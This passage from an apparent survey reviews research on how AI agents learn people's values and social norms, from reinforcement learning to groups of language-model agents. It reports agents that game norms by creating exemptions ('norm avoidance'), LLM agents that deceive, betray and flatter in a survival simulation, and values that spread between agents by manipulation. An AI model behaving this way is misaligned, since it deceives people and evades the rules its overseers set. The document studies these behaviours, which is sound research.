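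An observer has to infer both the person's values and the weight $\lambda$ from the demands. Suppose responders have accepted 500 and rejected 700, so the norm is 600, and three proposers each demand 660:

| Proposer | Demand by own values | Weight on values | Demand now | Next demand if accepted | Next demand if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 660 | 1 | 660 | 660 | 660 |
| Ben | 720 | 0.5 | 660 | 700 | 650 |
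| Cara | 840 | 0.25 | 660 | 720 | 645 |

Cara is much greedier than Ann, but the norm constrains her, so nothing in the current round distinguishes the two. If the responder accepts, the norm rises to 680 and the three proposers behave differently from one another. By then, an agent that had mistaken Cara for Ann would be bargaining badly on Cara's behalf.

If demands were exact numbers, two rounds with different norms would be enough to identify a proposer's values and weight. But demands in the study are whole numbers, so several combinations may still fit after a small change in the norm. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried every combination of values and weight, in steps of 0.01, on 100 simulated games. With four rounds or fewer, an average of 69 combinations fitted equally well. Even with more rounds, only about 60% of proposers had a single best combination.

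They then let the observer ask questions in two ways. It could play on as the responder, accepting or rejecting demands so as to move the norm into new territory. Or it could ask what the proposer would have demanded next if an earlier response had been the opposite, as in the last two columns of the table above. After ten observed rounds, the results were:

| Method | Proposers with a single best explanation | Extra questions |
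|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 57.4% | – |
| Playing on | 86.7% | 8.2 |
| Asking "what if" | 83.5% | 1.8 |

The hypothetical questions gain about 14 percentage points each, compared with less than four for playing on. But they may be harder for real people, who would have to remember the state of the game in a particular round and imagine it differently.

These results come from very favourable conditions. The observer knew the exact formula behind the demands, the proposers always acted consistently, and only two values and one norm were involved. The researchers had calibrated the simulated proposers on data from real players, but the two groups drifted apart. In round ten, the simulated proposers demanded 647 on average, compared with 584 for the real players. If $\lambda$ is 0, the person follows only the norm, so no number of rounds can reveal their values.

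### Learning what values mean and how much they count

The ultimatum game has one decision per round, whereas most agents face long sequences of decisions. Researchers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards that would explain someone's behaviour.

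In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use these methods to learn a separate reward for each value, and then the weight each person gives that value. They assume that members of a society agree on what its values mean in a given setting and differ only in how they weight them.

In the running example, a driver can take a city route that scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, or a motorway route that scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts double, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4. The driver therefore takes the motorway, even though the city route scores better on efficiency, which matters more to them.

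To learn such scores, the agent needs to know how much better one route is than another. Experts compare pairs of routes on one value at a time, giving a number

$$y = \frac{e^{A(\tau)}}{e^{A(\tau)} + e^{A(\tau')}}$$

where $A(\tau)$ is how well route $\tau$ serves the value. A result of 0.5 means the two are equal. In the example, the motorway gets 0.69 against the city route for sustainability, while the city route gets 0.57 against the motorway for efficiency. A neural network then learns rewards that reproduce these numbers. If the experts only said which route was better, the agent could not tell that the motorway's advantage in sustainability is larger than its disadvantage in efficiency.

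Once the agent has the rewards, it watches a particular person and adjusts the weights until its policy visits the same places and takes the same actions as often as that person does.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In the first, a firefighter balances professionalism, which includes not taking reckless risks, against proximity, which means saving as many people as possible. The method recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within 0.002 and predicted more than 99% of their preferences between random courses of action.

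The second simulation uses part of Shanghai's road network, with drivers who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. Here the agent learned to choose the same routes as every driver, but it sometimes got their values wrong:

| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |
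| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row does not care about sustainability, but the agent infers a weight of 0.15 for it. Fast roads in this network also use less fuel, so a driver in a hurry makes the same choices as one who wants to save fuel. The mistake does not affect the agent's route advice as long as the faster roads are also the cleaner ones. If a cleaner but slower road opened, the agent might wrongly recommend it to this driver. Even in the current network, any explanation the agent gave in terms of sustainability would be false.

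This is the same ambiguity as in the ultimatum game, except that it is between two values rather than a value and a norm. Norms can cause it here too, because the model represents them only by their effects, such as the chance of a fine. If the designer leaves the fine for speeding out of the model, a driver who slows down to avoid being fined will seem to value comfort or sustainability.

The simulated people were also ideal subjects because they always acted on their values and the agent had access to their complete policies instead of a limited sample of trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons from experts will be scarce in practice, and that people in a multicultural society may not agree on what a value means.

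### Rewarding an agent for its reputation

An agent that knows a society's norms still has to learn to follow them while doing its job. In *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025), the designer writes down the legal and safety norms, and a program learns the unwritten social norms from examples of behaviour. The system replaces any action that a written norm forbids with the closest permitted one, so the agent can never break these norms. The agent can still break a social norm, but doing so lowers its reputation.

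Reputation is a number $w$ from 0 to 1. At each step, the system measures how far the agent's action was from what the norms allow and turns this into a score $\delta$, which is 1 for full compliance and 0 for any deviation beyond a set tolerance. The reputation then becomes

$$w_{t+1} = \min\left\{w_t + \alpha\left(e^{w_t}-1\right) + 0.001,\; \delta_t\right\}$$

so it drops at once after a violation and recovers step by step, slowly at first. The designer sets $\alpha$, which controls how quickly the system forgives. With $\alpha = 10$, an agent regains a full reputation after four good actions. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it needs 45.

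The system multiplies each positive reward by the agent's reputation $w$ and each negative reward by $2-w$. An agent with a reputation of zero therefore receives no positive rewards and double the negative ones.

A small example shows why the speed of forgiveness matters. An agent loses 1 point per step and gains 100 for reaching a goal. The shortest path crosses a lawn, which a social norm says to avoid. The table shows the total reward for three paths, with later rewards counting slightly less:

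| Steps to regain reputation | Most time on the lawn | Less time on the lawn | Around the lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86 | 76 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 | 67 |
| 9 | −8 | 27 | 67 |

If forgiveness takes four steps, the worst offender has regained its full reputation by the time it reaches the goal, and it collects all 100 points. If forgiveness takes five steps, that agent arrives with a reputation of 0.26 and collects only 26 points. Slowing forgiveness further makes the lesser offence unprofitable as well, while the reward for going around stays the same. A designer can lower $\alpha$ until the compliant path earns the most.

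Varys and colleagues' main test is a simulated road junction where the agent has to give way to crossing traffic. The written norms cover the speed limit and right of way, and the social norms cover how people speed up and slow down. The agent earns more the faster it crosses. Varys and colleagues also ran two ablations, which are versions of the system with one part removed:

| Driver | Steps to cross | How it drives |
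|---|---|---|
| Simulated human drivers | 217–225 | Slow down and give way |
| Agent with both kinds of norm | 225 | Much like the human drivers |
| Agent with written norms only | 150 | Accelerates hard to get across without waiting |
| Agent with learned norms only | about 160 | Accelerates normally, then fails to give way |

The agent with both kinds of norm behaved this way only when forgiveness was slow. With recovery times of 4 or 15 steps, it crossed in about 200 steps, faster than any of the human drivers. With a recovery time of 45 steps, its speed differed from theirs by 0.8 km/h on average, and a statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.42). The same test found clear differences between the human drivers and the agents in both ablations.

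The ablations make a good case for keeping the two kinds of norm separate. The agent that used only learned norms could not rank giving way above gentle acceleration. It also copied the "human" drivers' speeding, which the written norms would have prevented. But those drivers came from the same traffic simulator that enforces the rules, with varied top speeds and accelerations, so the test does not show that the system can learn unwritten norms from real people, whose behaviour is messier. Varys and colleagues add that their agent may adopt any legal behaviour in the data, including antisocial behaviour.

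Because the agent treats written norms strictly, it cannot make an exception that the designer did not write, which is the same problem as in the example of the ambulance and the bollards.

### Learning the exceptions

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) presents a pipeline for agents that learn norms and their exceptions. The pipeline builds on the Jiminy advisor, with the learning agent in the role of Pinocchio.

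The pipeline starts with a norm from the designer, either written by hand or extracted from data with an existing method. An algorithm called ARIA then searches records of behaviour for circumstances in which the norm does not apply, and represents them as arguments that attack the norm or one another.

Next, a judge assesses what the agent has done. The judge contains an avatar for each stakeholder, which holds that stakeholder's arguments. In Alcaraz's example, a norm forbids stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis may stop, but only while they are in service. The police avatar attacks this exception if there is a parking space nearby or the road is fast. A taxi in service that stops on a quiet street with nowhere to park therefore commits no violation. If there is a free space nearby, the police argument defeats the exception and the ban applies again. As in Jiminy,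 a ranking of the stakeholders settles any remaining conflict.

Jiminy advises a device before it acts, whereas this judge evaluates only the result. This makes the avatars simpler to build, because they need no arguments about what might happen. The learning agent handles the uncertainty by keeping running estimates of the reward and the violations that each action will eventually lead to. It discards actions whose expected violations exceed a threshold. If all of them do, it keeps those with the fewest. It then picks the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

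Alcaraz keeps the estimates separate because, if violations only reduce the reward, a large enough reward can always make up for them. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation has other faults, since it erases losses and makes two violations no worse than one. *HAVA* avoids the first fault by increasing losses. It only partly avoids the second, because if an agent offends again when its reputation is already zero, the only penalty is that its reputation recovers later. The lawn example also shows that an agent may find a violation worthwhile when reputation recovers quickly. In Alcaraz's design, no fare is high enough to make up for an illegal stop when the taxi has a legal alternative.

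The simplest version counts all violations equally, so the agent would break one serious norm to avoid breaking two trivial ones. Alcaraz suggests weighting the norms or tracking them separately. A human operator can also switch individual norms on or off after training. This is useful in unforeseen situations, but hackers could exploit it, so the designer can exclude the most sensitive norms from this control.

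While developing the pipeline, Alcaraz noticed that agents can learn to get around a norm by creating circumstances in which it does not apply. For example, a taxi might declare itself in service just so that it can stop. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and rejects the suggestion that designers should simply write better norms, since serious design flaws have often gone unnoticed in computing. Preventing norm avoidance is difficult because agents must still be able to use exceptions legitimately.

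Alcaraz tested the parts of the pipeline separately: the learning agent in simulated taxi environments, ARIA on standard data sets, and remedies for norm avoidance in small artificial environments. Separate tests cannot show how errors in the learned exceptions would affect how the agent behaves. Such errors are likely where people routinely break a norm. If most drivers stop illegally outside a school, an algorithm that learns from their behaviour could wrongly treat the habit as an exception to the norm.

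### Moral conduct or rewarded conduct

An agent trained in any of these ways behaves well because good behaviour earns a reward or avoids a penalty. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask when such behaviour counts as moral. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral, legal, prudential and other standards have in common and how they differ.

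In Knoks and Slavkovik's analysis, an ordinary reward function sets a standard of self-interest for the agent. An action is good for the agent if it earns a positive reward, and right if it belongs to the policy that earns the most overall. Morality is a separate standard with a similar structure, and the two can conflict. They conclude that an agent needs a distinct moral reward function before anyone can call its actions moral or immoral. It acts morally if it follows a policy that is best by the moral reward function, regardless of what that policy earns by the ordinary one.

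They apply this test to three earlier designs. Noothigattu and colleagues trained an agent to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts, using rewards learned from demonstrations by players who avoided eating them. These rewards also reflect the players' wish to score points, so they mix morality with success in the game, and the test cannot be applied. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues come closer by giving each value its own reward function and ranking the functions, but they count the agent's own achievement as a moral value and allow it to outrank others. Their ranking also stays the same in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other cases a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

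By the same test, the reputation in *HAVA* does not provide a moral standard, because it combines compliance with the reward for crossing the junction quickly. Alcaraz's separate count of violations is closer to what Knoks and Slavkovik require. But it measures compliance with norms, and a ban on stopping in the road is legal rather than moral. Researchers on normative systems often assume that their norms are moral, but Knoks and Slavkovik decline to do so.

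Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also keep a separate reward for each value, but comfort and efficiency mostly serve the driver's own interest. An agent that perfectly learned the weights a driver gives these values would reproduce the driver's priorities, including selfish ones. To act morally by Knoks and Slavkovik's standard, the agent would have to know which of the learned values are moral, and behaviour alone does not show this.

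The test concerns how an agent's rewards are organised, not whether the moral rewards are correct. In the third design that Knoks and Slavkovik examine, by Abel and colleagues, an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them, so it learns to ask first and then do whichever it is told. The design passes the test in one respect, because it has a distinct ethical reward function. But in one of the two possible situations, that function gives 3 points for killing three people, so killing them counts as the right thing to do.

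## Values and norms in groups of language-model agents

A designer can read a moral reward function and correct it if, for example, it gives points for killing people. An agent built on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, usually has no such function and no store of norms. Its values and norms show up only in what it writes and does. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) points out that designers of earlier systems had to translate norms into logic by hand, whereas language models could interpret them from ordinary text and images. But an agent that takes its guidance from text can also pick up values from other agents' messages.

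### How a value spreads from agent to agent

*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) measures this spread. The researchers took 56 values from a survey by Schwartz and used language models to write ten yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether everyone should have the same opportunities. An agent answers each question in at most 50 words, and another model rates the answer from 0 (a clear no) to 10 (a clear yes). The scale is reversed for questions where a yes means rejecting the value. The agent's score for a value is the average of the ten ratings.

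To disturb a value, the researchers instruct some agents to support or reject it strongly, and show their answers to a target agent. They push against the target's usual view: towards 0 if it normally scores 6 or more, and towards 10 otherwise. The target reads answers from five agents, some of them disturbed, and then gives its own. After trying different mixtures, the researchers fit a straight line:

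$$y_i = \beta\,\bar{x}_i + c + \epsilon_i$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the average score of the answers the target reads in mixture $i$, $y_i$ is the target's own score, $c$ is a constant and $\epsilon_i$ is the error. The slope $\beta$ is the target's susceptibility. The target's score changes as much as the average score it reads if $\beta$ is 1, and does not change if $\beta$ is 0.

Suppose five agents each score 8 for equality, and two of them switch to 0. The average falls by 3.2 points, to 4.8. A target with a $\beta$ of 0.98 would drop by 3.1 points, and one with a $\beta$ of 0.28 by 0.9.

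For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the averages for Schwartz's ten basic values were:

| Basic value | Average $\beta$ |
|---|---|
| Stimulation | 0.70 |
| Tradition | 0.68 |
| Achievement | 0.63 |
| Security | 0.62 |
| Self-direction | 0.62 |
| Power | 0.60 |
| Conformity | 0.48 |
| Benevolence | 0.47 |
| Universalism | 0.42 |
| Hedonism | 0.42 |

Individual values varied more. Preserving one's public image had a $\beta$ of 1.05 and detachment from worldly concerns had 0.99. Liu and colleagues conclude that widely shared values that benefit others are the hardest to shift. Universalism and benevolence fit this explanation, but hedonism does not, and neither does social power, which was also among the most stable. Training may have given the model firm answers to some questions, including that it should not control other people.

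Average susceptibility also varied by model, from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma3-27B, with GPT-4o at 0.41. All five models tested are old by late-2026 standards, so these figures are a poor guide to the susceptibility of current models.

Some of the measured susceptibility is obedience to the standard prompt, which tells the target to examine the other answers and then update its own. Agents may also be swayed by a confident tone. When the researchers replaced the value-laden answers with ones that were only assertive, the target's score varied by 1.9 points on average, compared with 6.1 before, so about two thirds of the movement came from the values themselves. The ranking of values is less reliable, because new questions about the same values produced a ranking that matched the original only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.60).

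### From one agent to a network

For whole networks, Liu and colleagues disturb one agent and measure how far the final answers move:

$$SS = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{v \in O}\frac{|y_v^{pert} - y_v^{base}|}{\Delta_{pert}}$$

$O$ is the set of agents that give the final answers, $y_v^{base}$ and $y_v^{pert}$ are an agent's scores without and with the disturbance, and $\Delta_{pert}$ is the intended shift in the disturbed agent. In a variant that divides by the disturbed agent's actual shift, the average was 0.21 for a mesh, 0.16 for a chain, 0.13 for a star and 0.11 for a tree. The final answers in a mesh therefore moved about a fifth as far as the disturbed agent did. Disturbing a central agent had more effect than disturbing one at the edge, and an agent that heard from many undisturbed agents passed on less of the disturbance.

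Small differences in susceptibility compound when agents work in layers, each reading the answers of the layer before. If the layers follow the straight line, each one multiplies a shift by $\beta$. After three layers, 94% of the shift remains when $\beta$ is 0.98, 21% when it is 0.59 and 2% when it is 0.28. When Liu and colleagues disturbed all five agents in the first layer, the shift persisted for the most susceptible value and soon faded for the least susceptible.

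In a more realistic task, one agent outlined an opinion piece, another drafted it and a third revised it. Only the outlining agent was told to hold a particular value. On a scale from 1 to 7, support for detachment rose from 3.0 to 7.0 in the outline and was still 6.9 in the finished article. Support for national security rose from 4.0 to 7.0 and stayed there. Readers would get the slant either way, but the drafter and reviser could have passed the value on intact without adopting it, because the drafter's job was to write from the outline and the reviser was not supposed to add new claims.

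### Communities with different mixes of values

Answers to questions show what agents say about values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, studied what agents do when they depend on one another to survive. Their simulated community starts with 25 residents, all running GPT-4o, and three factories. Each day the residents exchange messages and choose actions, which include working, looking for a better workplace, giving resources away and attacking one another. A resident needs about one unit of resources a day and dies without it. A factory with $n$ workers and a maximum output of $C$ produces

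$$R = \frac{C}{1+e^{-0.3(n-6)}}$$

which its workers share equally.

The researchers used prompts to strengthen or weaken one of Schwartz's ten values at a time, without giving the agents roles or personalities. Their main measure was the average population over the run as a share of the starting population.

Weakening benevolence or security in every resident made the population collapse quickly. Strengthening power or stimulation kept the population low. Conformity made almost no difference. Surprisingly, weakening tradition led to a brief boom and a more robust community.

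The population changed abruptly when benevolence was weakened in about a quarter of residents, whereas strengthening power had its sharpest effect at around three quarters.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how close each community was to collapse. A community above a threshold size tends to recover towards a stable population, and one below it tends to die out. The difference between the stable population and the threshold is the number of residents a community can lose before it tends to die out. This margin was 19.0 with unmodified agents, 5.4 with weakened benevolence and 21.4 with weakened tradition. It was also smaller than with unmodified agents, at 11.2, when the residents cared less about power, so a community can apparently have too little of that value as well as too much.

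A designer who cared about something other than population might choose differently. Strengthening tradition slightly reduced the population, but it raised the cooperation score from 0.9 to 1.0 and the equality score from 0.5 to 0.7. Strengthening benevolence improved cooperation, equality and communication, but lowered daily output from 1.3 to 1.2 units per resident.

Another model, GPT-5, searched the logs for behaviour such as betrayal and deception. Both were much more common where residents valued power (a correlation of 0.87 in each case). In one run without benevolence, a resident sent reassuring messages to a weaker neighbour before attacking it. However, benevolence correlated with more flattery and undue agreement (0.79).

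These results may not fully apply elsewhere. Under the formula as printed, an extra worker always reduces everyone else's share. In a factory with a maximum output of 10, a lone worker gets 1.8 units, six workers get 0.8 each and twelve get 0.7 each. Residents therefore have a reason to want fewer colleagues, whatever their values. Zhang and colleagues kept these conditions the same throughout, so the differences between communities come from the prompts. But they accept that scarcity makes benevolence more important than it might be in a richer or better-regulated society, and that the exact tipping points depend on the model.

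### Whether such groups have norms

A community can cooperate because its members happen to be cooperative, without having a norm of cooperation. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose a way to tell the difference. They reject definitions that require a human psychology of norms, such as an inner motivation to enforce them, because language models may sustain norms by other means. Their own definition uses only behaviour, and it leads to three tests:

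| Test | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Do members come to behave more alike? | There is no pattern to explain |
| Social maintenance | Does the pattern disappear when members can no longer reward or punish one another? | The environment or earlier training may explain it |
| Multiple equilibria | Do repeated runs under similar conditions settle on different patterns? | The situation forces a single outcome |

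Social maintenance requires the members of a group to affect one another, to act as if they have something at stake, and to be able to improve or worsen that stake for others. Animals that all drink from the only pool in a dry landscape do not meet this test, because the landscape explains their behavior. A pattern that continues after enforcement ends still counts as socially maintained if the same community enforced it earlier.

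High-speed traders put pressure on one another, but they fail the test of multiple equilibria because competition pushes every such market towards the highest possible speed. A new cable cut the round-trip time for a signal between Chicago and New York from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. By contrast, countries can settle on driving on the left or the right.

Anagnou and Salge apply the tests to two earlier experiments. In the first, Zhu and colleagues told a model that several other participants had given the same wrong answer to a question it could answer correctly alone. The model often switched to their answer. This is not a norm, because the other participants are only lines of text and cannot react to what the model does. Anagnou and Salge suggest that the model has an "emulated stake" in agreement, learned from text by people to whom agreement mattered.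 As supporting evidence, Bito and colleagues found that five of six models conformed more readily in situations such as a vote by name or one that would affect a performance review.

In the second experiment, by Ashery and colleagues, 24 agents meet in random pairs and each picks one of ten names. Both gain 100 points if their names match and lose 50 if they don't. The group settles on one name, the agents can affect one another's scores, and the name varies between runs, so this convention passes all three tests. But the experimenters chose the scoring, so the result does not show what norms the agents would form by themselves. In a follow-up with pairs of words, Flint and colleagues found that groups above a certain size always settled on the same word if they reached agreement. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the words.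 Because the word no longer varies between runs above that size, the same convention can be a norm by this definition in a small group but not in a large one.

If every society ended up banning the killing of its own members, the ban would not meet the requirement of multiple equilibria, although most people would call it a norm. The definition works better for customs and conventions than for rules that any group needs to survive.

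The tests also apply to the two simulations described earlier. No agent in *ValueFlow* can reward or punish another, so the spread of a value there is not a norm. Zhang and colleagues' residents can help and attack one another, and they act as if survival matters to them, so their sharing may be a norm. Checking this would require removing the threat of attack and the chance of receiving help in return, and seeing whether the residents still shared.

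### Learning a group's norms from its reactions

A newcomer to a group has to work out its norms. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this, and whether a separate component for inferring norms helps. The newcomer, a small model, answers difficult exam questions and can improve its answers by discussing them with two better-informed agents. These agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows a hidden norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with "brimble". Otherwise they refuse to help, without explaining why. The 48 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so the model cannot know them from its training.

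Newcomers given only a record of the last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the norms, even when they ran on a leading model. A component that looked for the norm and edited the newcomer's messages to fit it improved both compliance and accuracy. The gains varied widely across norm types and models. Some of the improvement may have come simply from alerting the newcomer that a norm existed.

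The newcomers had more trouble telling norms from habits. Wynn and colleagues gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced, and the newcomers that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. In one case, the component correctly identified a required symbol but also concluded that every message needed a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". Comparing accepted messages with refused ones reduced this mistake but did not eliminate it.

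Children also copy pointless actions, but they do so less when copying takes more effort. The models did not become more selective. When the quirks were long, such as writing a sonnet before answering, and messages were limited to 200 words, the best component's compliance and accuracy both fell by more than half. An agent could avoid this by dropping one habit at a time and checking whether the other agents still replied. Wynn and colleagues did not study agents that decide when to watch and when to take part, and leave this for future work.

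### Norms for a role instead of personal preferences

An agent that could learn any group's norms would still need to know which ones to follow. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, such as the standards of a good assistant or, for a self-driving car, the rules of the road. They propose this as an alternative to satisfying people's preferences, which developers often describe as their aim.

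One of their reasons is that people build their preferences from values, norms and circumstances, so preferences are evidence of what matters to someone but don't settle it. Preferences change over time, can adapt to oppression or addiction, and may be incomplete when values cannot be compared. In such hard choices, a good assistant helps the user understand the options and leaves the decision to them, rather than inventing a ranking. It also refuses to help its user harm others, even if the user would prefer it to.

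Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that common training methods already work this way in practice. People who rate a model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they personally want it.

With many users, satisfying preferences also means combining them. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that, under certain assumptions, a system that respects unanimous preferences must maximise a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

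$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the assumptions that each person has a complete set of preferences and that one person's utility can be compared with another's. Finding the best outcome for everyone would also take an impossible amount of computation, and no company or government has an incentive to build a system that serves all of humanity equally. The researchers propose that the people affected by each kind of system negotiate its norms. Most users might enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, for example, but the norms could give copyright holders a veto.

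The main objection is that people may not agree on the norms either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a system could follow the norms people would agree to if they bargained, that separate systems can serve people whose choices barely affect others, and that agreeing on some norms is easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. This reply is convincing for a writing assistant but weaker for systems that seriously harm others, since separate systems don't help there and someone has to decide what the hypothetical agreement would be. That person has much the same power as whoever writes Jiminy's ranking of stakeholders.

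### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the argument to institutions. An AI system can do exactly what its company wants and still harm people if the company wants the wrong thing. In their example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for a platform and then quarterly revenue in the market. They want AI systems and institutions to share a representation of values that stays intact through these steps.

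Preferences do not meet this need because they record what people choose but not why, so compulsive scrolling looks the same as enjoying the company of friends. Written principles are open to interpretation. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" could justify giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the ideas. When the model chooses badly, its developers cannot easily tell which principle it misread. Written statements can also include political slogans that hide what people care about.

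Edelman and colleagues therefore call for "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value or norm without dictating which ones people should hold. A model might exclude things people want only as a means to something else, such as wealth. It might require a link to an actual community practice, or a reason why one value improves on another. Edelman and colleagues compare this to grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they say.

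Their most developed example is a method by Klingefjord and colleagues in which a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. The model asks participants what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. Some who first wanted the chatbot to quote the Bible against abortion later spoke of giving the girl the chance to consult trusted mentors. Participants then judge which value would be wiser to follow in that situation, and the method combines their judgements into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% considered the process and its result fair.

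Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. They also raise a problem with written values that applies to the interviews. After a long conversation with a model, it is hard to separate what people value from suggestions they merely accepted. A participant who moves from the Bible to trusted mentors may have discovered a deeper value or been led to a more moderate one, and high ratings for fairness do not show which happened.

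### Pairing a language model with formal rules

Formal models of norms and arguments are one way to supply the missing structure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using them to generate consistent arguments for training language models, or to check the models' output. Alternatively, a formal program could do the reasoning, and the language model would serve mainly to translate between that program and ordinary language. Sileno and Zurek note that existing hybrids typically apply formal norms after the model has chosen an action, though some use the norms to help choose it.

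*DeonticBench* (2026), a set of test problems about obligations, permissions and prohibitions in statutes and policies, includes a workflow in which a language model translates the rules and the facts of a case into Prolog, a programming language for logic. A separate program then works out the answer. People can inspect the translated rules and see which of them led to the result. But if the model mistranslates a rule, the program will still apply it. Such mistakes are easy to make, as the code for Townsend and colleagues' care robot showed.
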